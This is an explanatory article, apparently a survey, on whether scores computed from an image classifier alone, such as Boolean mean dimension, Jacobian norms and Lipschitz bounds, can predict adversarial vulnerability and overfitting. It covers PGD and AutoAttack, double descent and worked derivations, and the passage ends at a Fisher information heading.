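# Predicting adversarial vulnerability from a network's own sensitivity, without test data

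## What are adversarial vulnerability and overfitting, and why measure a network without test data?

Adversarial vulnerability is a neural network's weakness to small, deliberate changes in its input. For example, changing an image by an amount that a person would barely notice can make the network misidentify the object in it. Overfitting occurs when a network matches its training examples, including their accidental features, so closely that it does worse on new ones. Evaluators usually measure both with test data, which consists of examples with known answers that were not used in training.

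A sensitivity score measures how much a network's output changes when its input changes. An evaluator can compute some of these scores from the network alone, without its training or test data. Researchers have proposed these network-only scores as signs of overfitting and of general quality. A network whose output changes a lot when its input barely changes is plausibly also easy to attack, but this needs to be tested.

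### Adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which receive an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input numbers, chosen to give a wrong class the highest score.

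Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's prediction error. The changes were hardly perceptible. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

There are two common ways to define a "small" perturbation. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the l2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, the usual l-infinity limit is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and the usual l2 limit is 0.5. These limits allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 meets the l-infinity limit but gives an l2 size of about 1.74, far over the l2 limit. Changing a single number by 0.5 just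 meets the l2 limit but is about 16 times the l-infinity limit.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) sets out an ideal version, in which each test input has a smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which that perturbation exceeds the limit. No formula gives the smallest perturbation, so evaluators search for it with a program called an attack. If the attack finds a perturbation within the limit that produces a wrong answer, the network is vulnerable at that input. If it finds none, a better attack still might, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate.

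The most popular search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image, or at a random point within the limit, and computes how the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) would change with each input number. It then moves the image one step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step overshoots the limit, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. It repeats this process for several steps. Under an l-infinity limit, PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so every number moves by the same amount.

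PGD can fail badly, making a vulnerable network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. If all of a network's class scores are multiplied by a large constant, every prediction stays the same, but the network's stated confidence gets so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients look small or useless although adversarial perturbations exist nearby. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in one published CIFAR-10 defence, and that dividing the class scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

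Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

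RobustBench, the standard public ranking of defended networks, now uses AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the results of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks listed there under the 8/255 limit. On average, they classify 87.49% of test images correctly when the images are unaltered and 53.44% under attack. The most robust network reaches 93.6% and 75.28%.

Even these figures depend on how robustness is tested. When Scionis and colleagues changed the l2 limit from the RobustBench setting, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) added specially built examples to the training data and steered them towards the network's decision boundary. Those examples were easier to attack, typically with smaller perturbations, but standard robust accuracy hardly changed. In *Beyond Attack-Based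 Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat PGD and AutoAttack results as reference rankings, not ground truth, so a sensitivity score checked against robust accuracy is being compared with an estimate.

### Overfitting and double descent

Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples it has not seen. An overfitted network has a low training error but a clearly higher test error. Classical statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. The error falls while the model learns real patterns, then rises as the model starts to fit chance features of the training data.

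Large neural networks do not follow that prediction. Their test error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again as the network grows. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) described this pattern as a "double descent" curve.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived an exact formula for a case simple enough to work by hand. The task is to predict a number by linear regression from up to 100 features, given 40 training examples. The features carry a total signal of 1, unequally shared, and the noise has variance 0.04. The modeller adds features in order of usefulness. Once there are more features than examples, many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the modeller takes the one with the smallest coefficients.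 Their formula gives these values for the expected squared error on new data, a measure that, unlike an error rate, can exceed 1:

| Features used | 0 | 10 | 38 | 39 to 41 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared test error | 1.04 | 0.12 | 1.94 | infinite | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Below the threshold, the error is the product of two factors. The first is the noise plus the signal in the features left out, and the second is 1 + p/(n − p − 1), where p is the number of features and n is the number of examples. With 10 features, the first factor is about 0.09 and the second is 1.34, which gives an error of 0.12. With 38 features, the first factor is only 0.05 because the model uses nearly all the signal, but the second is 39. Past the threshold, a different formula applies and the error drops. In this example, the second descent never gets as low as the first, and the error later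 rises a little. If the modeller adds features in random order instead, the first descent disappears and the error is lowest when the model uses all 100 features.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in deep networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, at many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, which means they replaced 15% of the training labels with random wrong ones. Test error peaked at the interpolation threshold. Label noise made the peak much easier to see. Without it, the CIFAR-10 curve only flattened near the threshold, although networks trained on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset peaked even with clean labels.

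Their intuition is that at the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit the data, and forcing that fit to include wrong labels ruins its overall structure. A larger network can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and training can find one that absorbs the wrong labels and still does well elsewhere. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, write that the mechanism in deep networks is still not well understood, and find that averaging the predictions of several sampled networks largely removes the peak.

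Cheng and Spiegel also explain how the choice of labels affects comparisons between published error curves. They replace 20% of labels with a class drawn at random from all ten, so some replacements happen to be correct. Error measured against these corrupted labels equals 0.8 times the error against clean labels, plus 0.18, so a perfect classifier would have an error of 18%. Curves measured against clean and corrupted labels have the same shape, but their heights are not comparable.

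Double descent is partly a product of experimental conditions. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it is not expected under common practices such as early stopping, which halts training before the network fully fits the training data, and that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. Double descent is useful for work on sensitivity scores because it gives experimenters networks that overfit to a known degree.

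Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation concerns sensitivity to errors in the training labels. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) studied a separate question, whether the trained network also reacts more strongly to changes in its input. Their score, Boolean mean dimension (BMD), is roughly the average number of inputs that interact in a network's function when those inputs are random values of plus or minus one. They propose it as a "black-box test" for how close a network is to the threshold, and so as a signal of overfitting.

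### Four levels of data use

BMD needs no training or test data. Other measures need more, and some need less.

| What the evaluator must have | Measures |
|---|---|
| The weights only | Product of the layers' spectral norms |
| Generated inputs, or inputs unrelated to the task | BMD; Jacobian norm at such inputs |
| Real inputs from the task, without labels | Jacobian norm at those inputs |
| Labelled test data | Test error; robust accuracy |

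The spectral norm of a layer is the maximum factor by which the layer can stretch a change passing through it. Multiplying the norms of all layers gives an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch a change to its input. Computing this bound does not require running the network on any input. Research that uses only a network's weights has mostly tried to predict ordinary accuracy. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, examined hundreds of public pretrained models and found that norm-based measures correlate well with reported test accuracy among well-trained models, but often fail to distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used 120,000 small networks to show that networks trained on an unknown dataset can be ranked by accuracy from their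 weights alone.

The evaluator computes BMD by running the network on randomly generated inputs. Probe inputs are the inputs at which we measure a sensitivity score. BMD and the spectral-norm product are both network-only scores. A score that uses photographs from an unrelated public collection as probe inputs is a borderline case, because the evaluator needs real pictures, though none from the task.

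A Jacobian norm's place in the table depends on the inputs used to compute it. The norm measures the size of the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and those derivatives differ from one input to the next. Computing it at random noise requires only the network, while computing it at photographs from the task requires real data. If the evaluator differentiates the loss on the correct answer instead of the outputs, labels are needed as well. Wang and colleagues' score, which also uses input gradients, takes the true class for a labelled test image and the network's predicted class for an unlabelled public image. A report that "the Jacobian norm" predicts robustness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

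### Why an evaluator may have no test data

The simplest reason to measure a network without test data is that someone else holds the data. Test sets may be private or restricted, as Wang and colleagues note, and an outside auditor may receive a model without them. A competition organiser may want to screen entries without exposing the hidden test set. Martin and colleagues describe an even more common situation, in which people download a model that someone else trained and don't know the data, loss function or settings behind it.

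Speed is another reason to measure a network without test data, even for developers who have all the data. Training produces many checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, and a full attack on each is slow. Wang and colleagues needed 5.4 hours on one H100 graphics processor to test a single large network on 1,000 images with AutoAttack. Their gradient-based score ranked 14 networks in 18.2 seconds, using ten public images for each. They present it as a first screening before proper attacks, but a screening tool still has to put networks in roughly the right order.

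It is uncertain whether a score computed from the network alone can predict adversarial vulnerability or test error. BMD reflects the response to random changes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst change within a limit, and test error is measured on unseen examples that haven't been perturbed. A network could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered test images, while the best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5%.

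The first question is whether a score computed from the network alone predicts which networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The second is whether an evaluator who already knows a network's test error would learn more from the score. A score that only tracked test error could still help an auditor who has no data, but it would be of little use to a developer with a test set.

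## How is Boolean mean dimension defined and computed?

Boolean mean dimension (BMD) describes how far a function's output depends on combinations of inputs, as opposed to inputs acting one at a time. Take a function of two inputs, s₁ and s₂, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

f = 5 + 3s₁ + s₁s₂

Changing s₁ from −1 to +1 raises f by 8 if s₂ is +1, but by 4 if s₂ is −1. The effect of s₁ depends on s₂, so the two inputs interact. Most of the variation in f still comes from s₁ alone, so the BMD of f is 1.1, close to the value of 1 for a function with no interactions.

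### Splitting a function into parts

BMD is a special case of mean dimension, which starts from a decomposition that statisticians call the analysis of variance (ANOVA). The decomposition writes a function as a sum of parts, one for each subset of the inputs. Each part depends only on the inputs in its subset. The calculation goes from small subsets to large ones:

1. The part for the empty subset is the function's overall average, which is 5 in the example.
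2. For a single input, hold that input fixed, average over all the others, and subtract the overall average. Holding s₁ fixed gives 5 + 3s₁, so its part is 3s₁. Holding s₂ fixed gives 5, so its part is 0.
3. For a pair, hold both inputs fixed, average over the rest, and subtract every part already found for a smaller subset. In the example this leaves s₁s₂. Larger subsets follow the same rule.

If the inputs are statistically independent, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the whole function. In the example, 3s₁ has variance 9 and s₁s₂ has variance 1, for a total of 10. Mean dimension is the average subset size, with each subset weighted by its share of the variance:

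mean dimension = Σ |u| σᵤ² / σ²

Here u runs over the non-empty subsets, |u| is the number of inputs in u, σᵤ² is the variance of that subset's part, and σ² is the total variance. The example gives (1 × 9 + 2 × 1)/10 = 1.1. The mean dimension ranges from 1 to n, the number of inputs, and reaches n only when all the variance comes from the interaction among all n inputs. A constant function has no variance, so its mean dimension is undefined.

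A low mean dimension limits how much of a function's variance can come from interactions among many inputs. If the mean dimension is 2, for instance, interactions among 100 or more inputs can account for at most 1/99 of the variance, since any larger share would raise the mean above 2.

### Three examples with inputs of plus or minus one

BMD is the mean dimension of a function whose inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a constant plus multiples of single inputs, of products of two inputs, of products of three, and so on. This sum is the function's Fourier expansion, and the multipliers are its Fourier coefficients. A product of different inputs is itself +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The part for subset u is therefore a coefficient cᵤ times a product, and its variance is cᵤ². That turns the definition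 into

BMD = Σ |u| cᵤ² / Σ cᵤ²

with both sums over the non-empty subsets.

A linear function, such as 2s₁ − s₂ + 4s₃, has coefficients only for single inputs, so its BMD is 1 whatever the weights. The product s₁s₂ has one coefficient, for a pair of inputs, so its BMD is 2.

The majority function of three inputs returns whichever sign at least two of them share. Its expansion is ½s₁ + ½s₂ + ½s₃ − ½s₁s₂s₃. This gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 when all three inputs are +1, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 when one input is −1. Each squared coefficient is 1/4, so the single inputs account for 3/4 of the variance and the triple accounts for 1/4. The BMD is 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5.

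| Function | Variance from single inputs | From pairs | From triples | BMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s₁ − s₂ + 4s₃ | all | none | none | 1 |
| s₁s₂ | none | all | none | 2 |
| Majority of three | 3/4 | none | 1/4 | 1.5 |

BMD gives the average size of the interactions but not how their sizes are spread. For example, the majority function has no pairwise part, although its average of 1.5 might suggest a mixture of single inputs and pairs.

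In a neural network, interactions come from the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. A layer that only adds up weighted inputs creates none. In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) fed 200 independent random inputs to small untrained networks. The mean dimension was 1.86 with ReLU, an activation that replaces negative values with zero, and 1.05 with the smoother hyperbolic tangent.

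### The identity that makes it computable

Neither formula is practical for an image. Images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, and 784 inputs have more than 10²³⁶ non-empty subsets. But the numerator can also be computed by changing one input at a time.

Let Dᵢ be half the change in the output when input i goes from −1 to +1 and the other inputs stay the same. The influence of input i is the average of Dᵢ² over random values of the other inputs. The identity is

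BMD = (sum of the influences) / (variance of the output)

This follows from the Fourier expansion. A term without sᵢ has the same value before and after sᵢ changes, so it cancels in Dᵢ. A term containing sᵢ stays but loses its factor sᵢ. Dᵢ is therefore also a Fourier expansion, and its mean square is the sum of cᵤ² over the subsets u that contain i. Adding up the influences of all inputs counts each cᵤ² once for every member of u, so the total is Σ |u| cᵤ², the numerator of BMD.

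In the opening example, D₁ is 3 + s₂, which is 4 or 2, with a mean square of 10. D₂ is s₁, with a mean square of 1. These influences add up to 11, and dividing by the variance of 10 gives 1.1 again.

Counting confirms the BMD of the three-input majority function. If a function outputs only +1 and −1, an input's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the output, as *Hypercontractivity and its applications* (2011) notes. One of three voters can change a majority decision only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each input has an influence of 1/2. Dividing the total influence, 1.5, by the variance, 1, again gives a BMD of 1.5.

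The squaring matters once outputs can take other values. *On the sum of L1 influences* (2013) studies a version of influence that averages the absolute value of Dᵢ instead of its square. For the first input of the opening example, the absolute version gives 3 and the squared version gives 10. Only the squared influences add up to the numerator of BMD.

### Where the measure comes from

BMD joins two lines of research, the older of which is statistical. Hoeffding introduced the variance decomposition in 1948, and Sobol' proposed it for numerical integration in 1969. Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, traces mean dimension to work by Caflisch and colleagues in 1997 and by Owen in 2003. Liu and Owen (2006), in *Estimating mean dimensionality of analysis of variance decompositions*, used it to gauge how hard a function is to integrate by quasi-Monte Carlo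 sampling, which replaces random points with evenly spread ones.

In *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, Hoyt and Owen (2020) then applied the measure to a neural network that classifies MNIST digits. Hahn and colleagues extended the work to larger image networks and to estimates from an existing dataset. Hoyt and Owen credit Liu and Owen with the one-input-at-a-time identity, while Hahn and colleagues credit Owen's 2003 paper.

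The other line comes from theoretical computer science, where Kahn, Kalai and Linial introduced Fourier analysis of Boolean functions in 1988. Many of its examples are voting rules, where an input's influence is the chance that one voter decides the election. Total influence is the sum of all the inputs' influences, and BMD is total influence divided by the variance. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) describe total influence as a measure of the "average degree" of the Fourier expansion and show that it is never smaller than the variance, so BMD cannot fall below 1. Demyanenko and colleagues took total influence from O'Donnell's 2014 textbook of the same name.

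### Estimating BMD by sampling

The average over all input settings is still out of reach for 784 pixels, but a random sample of settings is enough. This is the Monte Carlo method:

1. Set every pixel to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, run the network and record its output.
2. Flip the first pixel only and run the network again. Halve the change in output and square it.
3. Restore that pixel and do the same for each of the others, then add up the squares.
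4. Repeat the whole procedure for N random inputs and average the N sums. This estimates the total influence.
5. Divide by the variance of the N outputs recorded in the first step.

Each random input takes 785 network evaluations, one for the input itself and one for each flipped pixel, so a thousand inputs take 785,000. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the same number of inputs takes about 3.1 million evaluations. A classifier returns the scores for all its classes at once, so ten classes need no more evaluations than one. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the evaluator doesn't need the weights or gradients, and gradient masking cannot interfere with it.

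The majority function shows how precise such an estimate is. In six of its eight input settings, the inputs split two to one and flipping either member of the majority changes the result, so the sum in step 3 is 2. In the two unanimous settings, the sum is 0. The sum has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so an estimate of the total influence from 100 random inputs has a standard error of about 0.09. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error falls to about 0.009.

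Hoyt and Owen compared three ways of arranging the evaluations. The first, "radial", is the procedure above. The second draws a fresh pair of inputs for every measurement. The third, "winding stairs", changes one pixel after another without restoring any, so each output is used in two comparisons.

| Arrangement | Evaluations for n pixels | With n = 784 and N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs | 2Nn | 1,568,000 |
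| Radial | N(n + 1) | 785,000 |
| Winding stairs | Nn + 1 | 784,001 |

The arrangements that need fewer evaluations are not always better. In the radial one, a single starting input with an extreme output distorts all n comparisons. Hoyt and Owen calculated that, for a product of n normally distributed inputs, the radial arrangement is only about 3/n as efficient as fresh pairs when n is large. The problem disappears for a product of random signs, because every squared half-change is exactly 1. On their MNIST network, a version of winding stairs that restarts after each full pass did best. They used up to two million passes, or about 1.6 billion evaluations, far more than a quick screening would allow. For a random feature model, a closed formula replaces the sampling.

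Retraining a network also changes its mean dimension. Demyanenko and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 from 30 random starting points each. Before training, the variance of mean dimension across runs ranged from 2.8 to 792. After training, it was below 0.08 for 15 of the 18 networks they list and between 2.7 and 4.3 for the other three. Differences of a few tenths between two trained networks may therefore be due to chance.

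### Why the probe inputs are random

Mean dimension is hard to measure on real images. For inputs in general, the influence of a pixel is half the mean squared change in output when that pixel gets a new random value. (With coin flips, the new value differs half the time, and this definition agrees with the earlier one.) On real images, the new value has to come from the pixel's distribution given the other 783 pixels. Nobody knows that distribution, and a dataset doesn't contain many copies of one image that differ only in one pixel.

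The variance split depends on independent inputs, as Hahn and colleagues point out, so knowing the distribution would not be enough. Suppose two pixels always have the same value, +1 or −1, and the output equals the first pixel. Redrawing either pixel given the other always returns the value it already had, so the output never changes and both influences are 0. The identity then gives a mean dimension of 0, below the supposed minimum of 1.

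Hahn and colleagues tried two ways around this. One replaces a pixel's value with the value of the same pixel in another randomly chosen image. It works well when the inputs are independent. For a network trained on a standard test function with a known mean dimension of 1.24, the average estimate was 1.241. When pixels are dependent, though, the result is no longer a mean dimension, and the altered images can be unrealistic because the method ignores how pixels depend on each other.

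Their other method converts the images to principal components, which are combinations of pixels that are uncorrelated across the dataset. An extra layer at the front of the trained network turns the components back into pixels, and the evaluator varies one component at a time. Uncorrelated components are not strictly independent, and the score measures interactions among components instead of pixels. Both methods need images from the task.

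Demyanenko and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using random binary images instead of realistic ones. Each pixel is an independent coin flip, so knowing the other pixels doesn't change its distribution. This makes the variance split exact, and the evaluator needs no data. But the inputs look like black-and-white static, so BMD describes the network's behaviour far from the images it was built to classify. They call it a proxy for this reason. Other random distributions could also be used.

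### Choices for classifiers

The definition assumes a single output, but a classifier has one per class, so Demyanenko and colleagues compute a BMD for each class and average them. They use log-probabilities as the outputs. The network's last step, softmax, turns class scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total, and log-softmax takes the logarithm of those probabilities. Hahn and colleagues instead used the negative log-probability of the correct class, which requires labelled images.

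In Hoyt and Owen's MNIST network, the mean dimension depended heavily on which output was measured. With each pixel randomly black or white, the mean dimension of the raw class scores was between 1.66 and 1.79 for all ten digits. For the softmax probabilities, it was between 8.7 and 18.7 for nine of the digits. The estimate for the digit 1 was 936, which is impossible because mean dimension cannot exceed the number of inputs, here 784. The network's probability for that digit hardly varied on random noise, so the calculation divided by a tiny variance and magnified the sampling error. The other softmax values were higher than those for the raw scores because exponentiating turns sums into products, which can have a high mean dimension.

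BMD also depends on the range of the inputs. Demyanenko and colleagues scale their training images so that pixels lie between −1 and +1, which makes the probe values the darkest and brightest a pixel can be. When they trained random feature models on images scaled to wider ranges, BMD followed the same pattern across model sizes, but its absolute values changed. Comparing BMD values between networks is therefore meaningful only if the networks share an input scaling.

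### What BMD ignores

Shifting a raw score f or rescaling it by a nonzero constant does not change its BMD. If f is replaced by af + b, where a and b are constants and a is not zero, b cancels when two outputs are subtracted, and every change in output is multiplied by a. Every influence and the variance are therefore multiplied by a², so the ratio stays the same.

BMD therefore doesn't measure how strongly the output responds. The functions 0.01s₁ and 1,000s₁ both have a BMD of 1. This is reasonable if the same constant multiplies every class score, since that changes neither the predictions nor which perturbations succeed. But adding a constant to one class's score changes the margins, and possibly the predictions, without changing any class's raw-score BMD.

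Rescaling the raw scores can change the BMD of the log-probabilities, because log-softmax is nonlinear. Consider two classes with raw scores s₁ + s₂ and −(s₁ + s₂). Both scores are linear, so each has a BMD of 1, but the BMD of the log-probabilities is 1.18. Multiplying both raw scores by 10 raises it to 1.32, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 1.00, although the ranking of the classes stays the same. When Demyanenko and colleagues' version of BMD differs between two networks, part of the difference may therefore come from how confident the networks are.

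## What do Jacobian norms, Lipschitz bounds and Fisher information measure?

Jacobian norms, Lipschitz bounds and Fisher information measure how strongly a network's output responds to its inputs. They rely on derivatives, which give the rate at which each output changes with each input. Boolean mean dimension (BMD) instead describes how the inputs interact.

### The Jacobian and its two norms

A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 input numbers into ten class scores, so it has 30,720 derivatives at each image. The input-output Jacobian, J, is the matrix of these derivatives, with one row per class score and one column per input number. A small input change δ changes the output by approximately Jδ. In a network with ReLU activations, the approximation is exact when δ is small enough, because the network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space.

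Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and its Jacobian at some point has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Raising the first input by 0.01 raises the outputs by 0.03 and 0.04. Raising the second input by 0.01 raises only the second output, by 0.05.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07. It gives the average response to random noise. Add independent noise with mean 0 and variance s² to each input. Each output then changes by a weighted sum of the noise values, with the entries of its row as weights. Squaring that sum produces products of different noise values, which average to zero, and squares of single noise values, which average to s². Adding up the outputs gives

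expected squared output change = s² × (Frobenius norm)²

With s = 0.01, the expected squared change is 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005, so a typical output change is about 0.07. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak, Bahri and colleagues use this result to interpret the norm as average-case sensitivity.

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which J can stretch a change in the inputs. In the example it is 6.71, which J reaches when both inputs rise by the same amount. A change of length 1 in that direction, (0.71, 0.71), moves the outputs by (2.12, 6.36), which has length 6.71. A change of (0.71, −0.71) has the same length but moves the outputs by only 2.24. The squares of these two factors, 45 and 5, add up to 50, the square of the Frobenius norm.

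Matrices with the same Frobenius norm can have different spectral norms:

| Rows of J | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 7.07 | 5 |
| (3, 0) and (4, 5) | 7.07 | 6.71 |
| (5, 5) and (0, 0) | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Random noise moves the output equally far on average for all three matrices, but an attacker who can choose the direction of the perturbation moves it 41% further with the third matrix than with the first.

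A program computes J by working backwards through the network from one output at a time. Each backward pass gives one row of J, so each image needs one pass per class. That means ten passes for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs. At ImageNet's usual image size, J has about 150 million entries.

### Raw scores, probabilities or loss

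The value of a Jacobian norm depends on which output the evaluator differentiates. Raw class scores are the simplest choice, but a prediction depends only on the differences between them. Suppose the two outputs of the earlier matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), are the scores of two classes. Raising both inputs equally changes the scores most, by 6.71 per unit of input change, but both scores rise, so the gap between them changes by only 4.24. An attacker would prefer the direction (0.20, 0.98), which changes the scores less, by 5.72, but changes the gap by 5.10.

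Probabilities avoid this problem because softmax depends only on differences between scores. But they bring in the network's confidence. With two classes, the derivative of a class's probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the gap, and p(1 − p) is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain. The table shows the size of three derivatives when the gap's own derivative is 1:

| Output differentiated | 50% sure | 99% sure and right | 99% sure and wrong |
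|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between raw scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Loss on the correct class | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The loss distinguishes confident errors from confident successes, but it requires labels. The Jacobian of the probabilities can be computed without labels, but its norm shrinks equally whether a confident prediction is right or wrong. Novak and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this shrinkage with more than two classes. With ten classes, and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine, the formula implies that raising the top probability from 50% to 99% shrinks the norm by a factor of about 28. In their experiments, some misclassified test images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

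A small probability Jacobian can therefore come from overconfidence instead of robustness. Suppose a network has one input x and two class scores, x and −x. It predicts the first class when x is positive, so at x = 0.5 an attacker has to lower the input by more than 0.5. Multiplying both scores by 10 changes neither the prediction nor the perturbation the attacker needs, but it makes the derivatives of the raw scores ten times larger. At x = 0.5, the derivative of the first class's probability falls from 0.39 to 0.0009, while at the decision boundary, x = 0, it rises from 0.5 to 5. The same loss of gradient at high confidence stops projected gradient descent (PGD) in some cases of gradient masking.

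Even so, Novak and colleagues found that the raw-score version predicted test performance less well than the probability version. This may be partly because confidence directly affects the test loss. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) found that applying softmax to a network's outputs greatly reduced its largest Jacobian norm over the training inputs. Published Jacobian norms are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same kind of output.

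### Lipschitz constants and their bounds

A Jacobian describes the network at one input. The Lipschitz constant covers a whole set of inputs. It is the smallest number C for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y in the set, where the double bars stand for length. The function x² has a Lipschitz constant of 2 between −1 and 1, and of 20 between −10 and 10. Over all numbers it has none, because it gets steeper without limit.

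For a differentiable function on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant C equals the largest spectral norm of the function's Jacobian in that region. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes it as worst-case sensitivity to small input perturbations. Because C depends only on the input and direction where the function changes fastest, a steep spot far from any realistic image can determine its value.

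Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Evaluators use bounds instead. For a lower bound, they compute the Jacobian's spectral norm at many sampled inputs and keep the largest value. The true constant cannot be smaller, but it may be larger because the sample may miss the steepest point. An evaluator could also apply the definition directly to pairs of inputs, but this can miss steep places between them. On one small network, Khromov and Singh got a lower bound of 8.8 from pairs of training inputs and 19.4 from Jacobians at the same inputs.

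The usual upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' spectral norms, which can be computed from the weights alone. ReLU contributes a factor of at most 1 because it never increases the distance between two inputs.

The upper bound can be far too high because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same change as much as possible. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every change as it was, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 100. Twenty such pairs would still have a constant of 1, but their upper bound would be 10⁴⁰.

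Khromov and Singh measured the gap between the bounds in real networks. Their simplest case was a network with two inputs, each between −5 and 5, which they trained to separate three classes using 45 examples. They could check the result by computing the Jacobian at a million points across the whole region:

| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, from the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Largest norm at a million points | 144.2 |
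| Upper bound, from the weights | 389.1 |

The lower bound was 6% below the dense estimate, while the upper bound was 2.7 times that estimate. The network was steepest near its decision boundaries, which ran close to training points, so a small sample was enough.

The bounds were much further apart for ResNet50, a 50-layer image network trained on ImageNet, where the upper bound exceeded the lower one by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

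A dense check is impossible for images of that size, so Khromov and Singh looked for steeper inputs in a smaller network, ResNet18. They blended pairs of the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms. The norms at the blended images were higher than at ordinary ones, but by less than a factor of two. In six CIFAR-10 networks, computing the lower bound on inputs adversarially perturbed with PGD raised it in three cases, by at most 4.5%, and reduced it in the other three. This suggests that the lower bound is a reasonable estimate near real images, but it doesn't rule out much steeper places elsewhere.

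The lower bound also depends on the size of the sample. For ResNet18, random sets of 50,000 ImageNet images gave an average of 220, which was 21% below the value for the full training set. Sets of 200,000 gave 249, which was 11% below. Comparisons between networks should therefore use the same number of inputs, and preferably the same inputs. Khromov and Singh estimate that evaluating the lower bound for a single checkpoint on all of ImageNet takes almost as much computation as training the network.

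The upper bound takes much less compute, and only an upper bound can guarantee that no perturbation within a limit changes a prediction. For ResNet50, the bound is too large for that guarantee to be useful. A loose bound might still rank similar networks correctly, and in Khromov and Singh's convolutional networks both bounds peaked near the interpolation threshold. Comparing networks of different depths is riskier because the bound can become looser with every layer.

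Some networks have no upper bound of this kind. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so they can become steeper without limit, as x² does. Khromov and Singh therefore report only lower bounds for transformers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a formula for a vision transformer in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, but they treat the inputs to each attention layer as bounded and drop a term that they expect to be small. The formula is therefore an approximation and cannot guarantee robustness.

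### Fisher information

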